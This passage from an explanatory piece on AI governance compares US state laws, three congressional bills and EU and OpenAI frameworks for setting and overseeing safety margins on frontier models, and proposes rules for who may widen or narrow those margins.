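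Governments can overrule a company, but they act slowly. California and New York already have laws requiring developers to reduce catastrophic risks, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. In Congress, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else they would require:

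- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a particular model, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow.

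Schiff's bill would give the government the clearest say over a margin at release. But a developer could still use a model internally while waiting for approval, so the draft SAFE AI Act might do more to protect the margin during training. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute would grow 27-fold in that time, or 729-fold at the doubled pace, so a number legislators set today could be badly out of date before anyone enforced it.

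The European AI Office can question the margins that companies choose, but it does not set them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, is separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could therefore relax its voluntary rules without changing what it had told regulators, as long as it still met its legal duties.

Toh and Jain consider regulators authoritative but slow and coarse, while developers are fast but lack independent verification. They would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define and oversee levels of access. Such a body could combine technical knowledge with independence from the developer, but it would need access to private test results and the legal power to act on them.

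Executives should be able to widen a safety margin immediately, because waiting for permission could let a model pass the threshold. To narrow it, they should have to publish their reasons and get the consent of someone who does not gain from an earlier release. That person should also review the margin when progress speeds up. Otherwise a company could keep testing every six months while its models improved twice as fast, and the margin would shrink without anyone's approval.
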